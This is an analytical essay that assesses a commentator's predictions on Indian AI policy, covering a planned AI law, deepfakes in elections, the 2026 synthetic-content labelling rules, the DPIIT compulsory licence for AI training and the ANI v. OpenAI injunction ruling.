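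The policy lasted about seven months. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). On 11 June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new AI-specific law because the world of AI was "very different" from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, suggests that the government might make the new law part of its long-running revision of that Act.

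In early July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but the time had probably come for separate legislation. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that he would not give a date. Within a week, he said the ministry would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting.

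Vaishnaw has since named subjects for the law but not the duties it would impose. On 8 October he said that the promised consultation paper would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm. He added that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He assigns companies more responsibility than Bal does, who writes that it is shared with users. But the ministry plans to consult the public before it legislates, as Bal recommended. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models.

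Those models could reopen the question of government permission. In July Krishnan observed that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now "regulating access to certain frontier models", the most capable ones. He called for "well-calibrated" rules that would not stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), but did not propose a permit. If India did require one for a handful of frontier models, two of Bal's objections would be much weaker, because the rule would not cover the food-delivery bot and few start-ups could afford to train such a model. Her objection to the word "unreliable" would still apply unless the law specified exactly which dangers officials were testing for.

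## Deepfakes and copyright in AI training

Before she wrote about Grok, Bal warned in ThePrint in September 2023 that deepfakes can cause geopolitical rifts. She wanted the state to do more about them and argued that it should fund the detection of manipulated videos. In January 2024 she made two forecasts in ThePrint, about deepfakes in that year's elections and about the copyright suits against AI companies.

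### The 2024 election

Bal expected deepfakes "to be everywhere" in 2024, driven by elections in India and the United States. She thought the 2023 cases were isolated, even the best-known Indian one, in which someone put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body. As evidence that politics would make deepfakes more common, she cited an India Today sting in which Rohit Kumar, the "political manager" of the Delhi marketing agency Obiyan Infotech, told undercover reporters that the main trend was to alter what a politician said in a speech. She also cited an American advertisement that used an AI-generated version of Donald Trump's voice.

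The Deepfakes Analysis Unit verifies suspicious clips that the public sends to its tipline. In a 2024 article for the World Economic Forum, it reported seeing fewer deepfakes during the election cycle but more videos with synthetic audio tracks. It also reported many "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools.

Bal therefore seems to have overestimated the volume, although a tipline is a poor way to measure it. The unit sees only what people find suspicious and bother to forward, so a convincing fake in a family chat group might never reach it. She was more accurate about the form, since both of her political examples involved changing a politician's words, as a synthetic audio track over real footage does.

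### Platforms, suppliers and toolmakers

On 26 December 2023, the government sent social media companies an advisory reminding them to watch for misinformation. Bal thought this would achieve little because most of the problem lay "offline", with the firms that made the fakes. She wrote that no regulation or advisory would stop deepfakes from spreading across platforms and encrypted chat apps until the authorities found and shut down "all outfits like Obiyan Infotech".

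Bal is right about encrypted apps, since a service that cannot read a message cannot check the video inside it. But her test is too strict. No government will find every firm that supplies deepfakes, and removing a fake from a platform after an hour still reduces the number of people who see it, even if copies survive elsewhere. Closing the suppliers would also not stop their customers. Political parties used deepfakes in the 2024 campaign, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, and a party that lost its contractor could hire someone to make them in-house.

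Her argument also leaves out the companies whose software makes the fakes. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit reported misuse to ElevenLabs, which sells voice-generation tools, and the company banned several users who had made synthetic voices to spread misinformation. Such bans do not require anyone to raid an office in Delhi, but they help only when the maker used a commercial service that keeps accounts.

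### Public money for detection

The government has since done roughly what Bal asked for in 2023, though there is no sign that her column was the reason. By August 2024, central and state governments were testing anti-deepfake tools, according to Fazal's (2024) *Centre, State governments testing anti-deepfake tech, likely to launch this year*. MeitY also invited start-ups and others to propose detection tools that combine deep learning with provenance techniques, which check a file's origin and history, according to Inc42's *MeitY Seeks Proposal To Build AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Tool*. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, selected detection projects in 2025.

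Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the fact-checking organisation Factly, said in a December 2025 article carried by Magzter that existing detectors cannot conclusively prove a clip is synthetic if it lasts less than ten seconds. He was seeing such clips more often.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss deceptions that use real footage. In November 2023, Prime Minister Modi warned about deepfakes after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing a garba, a traditional dance. Waghre (2026) points out in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the video was real footage of a man known as Modi's lookalike, so a detector would have correctly classified it as authentic. Fact-checkers have to establish who is in a video and when it was filmed, which better detection software does not do.

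### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY's binding rules on synthetically generated information took effect on 20 February 2026, as amendments to the IT Rules. They cover audio and visual material made or altered by computer so that it passes for a real person or event. Routine editing, such as adjusting a photograph's colours, is exempt. The rules would cover Grok's fabricated photographs of women but not its written answers about politicians.

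A service that offers tools for making synthetic content must label that content and embed metadata in the file so that others can trace it to the service. Large social networks must also ask users to declare at upload whether their content is synthetic, and then use technical measures to check the answer.

The rules also give platforms three hours to act on a court or government removal order, down from 36 hours according to an explainer by NeGD, the government's e-governance division. Election Commission directions already gave political parties three hours to take down their own deepfake posts during election periods. A platform that neglects its duties under the rules risks losing its safe harbour.

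The government's case rests on the harm deepfakes do. NeGD's explainer lists defamation, impersonation, deception and sexual images made without consent, and treats all of them as more serious during elections. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi called for restrictions on AI in "deepfakes, crime and terror activities". Short deadlines make sense for such harms, because a fake released on the eve of a vote can mislead voters within 36 hours. But they also leave a platform almost no time to question an order or decide whether a clip is forgery or satire.

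An October 2025 opinion piece in Deccan Herald criticised the burden of detection the draft would impose. It argued that identifying synthetic content across India's 22 official languages and hundreds of dialects would take much better models than companies have, and a lot of computing power. It also objected that the ministry had allowed barely two weeks for comments. The point about detection applies to the final rules too, because a network cannot check a user's declaration without a working detector. Public funding of the kind Bal proposed would help, particularly if the government shared the resulting tools with companies that cannot build their own.

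Labels also depend on the person making the content to cooperate. An advertising agency using a mainstream image generator will probably leave the label on, but a firm paid by a campaign to fake an opponent's speech will strip out the metadata and make a false declaration. Bal made a similar complaint about the 2023 advisory, but she does not appear to have commented on the 2026 rules. ThePrint's list of her articles in December 2025 included nothing on the draft, and she may well view a binding labelling duty differently from an advisory.

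### Why Bal expected one-time settlements

George R.R. Martin, the New York Times and others sued OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. One expert suggested that the newspaper might want a continuing royalty. Bal replied in ThePrint that "such expectations are not going to pan out".

Bal argued that royalties typically accrue with each use. A streaming service, for example, can count a song's plays and pay the musician a little for each one. But when a chatbot answers a question, there is "almost no way to discern" which sources it drew on. Chatbots can reproduce their training text word for word, but she considered these cases rare and impossible to monitor. She also thought AI companies would probably remove unauthorised material from their training data eventually, which would leave nothing to pay continuing royalties for. She concluded that the copyright suits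 would most likely end in one-time settlements.

One of the largest American cases did end that way. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The sum does not depend on how often its models draw on each book. But the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the company was paying for the piracy, and the settlement is little evidence of what a licence to train would cost. Universal Music's settlement with the AI music company Udio a month later fits her forecast less well, because it included licences for a new service, which could bring continuing income. Neither was among the suits she named.

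American results may not carry over to India. Stephens, who blogs about copyright, explains that US courts can award large fixed damages for each infringement, which gives AI companies a strong reason to make deals. Indian law has no such provision, so an Indian publisher has less leverage over them.

Bal's argument is weak where it concludes that nobody can pay a royalty because nobody can trace an answer to its sources. A government can set royalties without counting uses, by charging a percentage of a company's revenue and dividing the proceeds by some other rule. An Indian government committee proposed this less than two years after her column.

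### A compulsory licence

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, set up the committee in April 2025. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy works for training without asking or paying. The content industry's representatives all wanted voluntary licences, which each copyright owner could grant or refuse.

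*One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the DPIIT committee's working paper, rejects both separate negotiations with copyright owners and a free exception for AI training. With perhaps a billion copyright owners online, negotiating separately would cost too much, and large companies that had already gathered their data would keep an advantage over newcomers. A free exception would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation".

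The committee instead recommended a mandatory blanket licence. AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not withhold their work. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central non-profit body formed by the rights holders. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. The central body would pass the money to one organisation for each class of work, such as music or film, and each organisation would pay its own members and any other registered owners. According to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), developers would owe a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue once they commercialised their systems.

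A hypothetical example shows how the levy avoids tracing. Suppose a chatbot company earns 1 billion rupees in a year and the levy is 2 per cent, so it owes 20 million rupees. If half of that goes to news and a small newspaper owns 1 per cent of the registered articles, the newspaper receives 100,000 rupees. Nobody has to examine the chatbot's answers to calculate this, and the company would owe the same amount if it had earned the same revenue from ten times as many questions.

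So a continuing royalty is possible even if Bal is right about tracing. The committee largely agrees with her about tracing, and it rejects voluntary licences partly because measuring how much each work contributes to a model's output would be very difficult. But the central body faces the same difficulty when it divides the money. In the example, the newspaper gets 100,000 rupees whether its reporting shaped thousands of answers or none.

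### Objections to the licence

Bal criticised the plan in The Indian Express on 16 December 2025, in an article headlined to the effect that India was trying to fix the copyright problem and "doing it wrong". Takshashila (2026), a policy submission from an Indian think tank, cites her point that royalties might never reach creators, because India's existing welfare boards have a poor record of paying out what they collect. Her example is a labour welfare fund holding 5,200 crore (52 billion) rupees.

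This objection is better than the one about tracing because it concerns what happens after a levy has raised money. The comparison is imperfect, since rights holders would form the new body themselves and would have a direct interest in getting paid. Copyright societies are a closer comparison, and they also have a weak record, according to BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India*. Takshashila adds that the body would have to verify the identities and bank details of a vast number of owners. Large music labels and newspapers would manage the paperwork, but a poet who posts online might never hear of the scheme.

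Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted to allow text and data mining for both commercial and non-commercial purposes, provided the developer had lawful access to the material. Under its proposal, owners of freely accessible material could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and owners of material behind a paywall or login could forbid mining in their contracts. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that Nasscom also objected that the levy would amount to a tax on innovation.

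The majority answered that opting out favours large owners, because small creators often do not know they can do it and cannot tell whether a developer has respected their choice. An opt-out notice also has no effect once someone has copied the work elsewhere. These are serious problems, but the majority's plan removes the choice altogether. A novelist who objects to AI training on principle could refuse under Nasscom's scheme, at least on paper, but not under DPIIT's.

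The plan still has defenders. BasisPoint Insight's *Haunsla, Eendhan, Badla*, published in May 2026, argues that without a licensing regime, regional publishers and independent creators have little bargaining power beyond lawsuits they can hardly afford.

### ANI v. OpenAI

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over the use of its reports to train ChatGPT, and asked for an injunction while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026, holding that, prima facie (on a first view of the evidence), the training fell within India's fair dealing exception. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright, and as a "narrow escape" for OpenAI.

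The judge also weighed the consequences. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, an injunction would harm the development of language models in India and millions of ChatGPT users, and training would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan presents this as a disagreement with DPIIT. However, the cost argument is stronger against voluntary licences than against DPIIT's single licence, which was designed to spare developers from negotiating with many sources. The larger conflict is over whether developers owe anything. If training is fair dealing, they do not need a licence, and Parliament would have to create the duty to pay.

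Verma, in *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, objects that the court stretched the private-use exception in section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act to cover commercial training. DPIIT had already warned that fair dealing was a poor defence for the industry to rely on, because each developer has to prove it on its own facts, including how much it copied and whether its product replaces the original.

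The order is not a final judgment, and a commentary on Chambers stresses that the main suit is still pending. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) advises developers not to treat the order as permission. But the order has weakened ANI's bargaining position for now, and it points to an outcome Bal did not consider in January 2024, in which publishers receive neither a royalty nor a settlement.

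DPIIT's committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but the paper had still not appeared in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). It is supposed to cover who owns what an AI system produces and who is liable when the output infringes copyright. It would therefore have to address the word-for-word copying that Bal set aside as too rare to monitor, and how much of the blame the user who prompted it shares.
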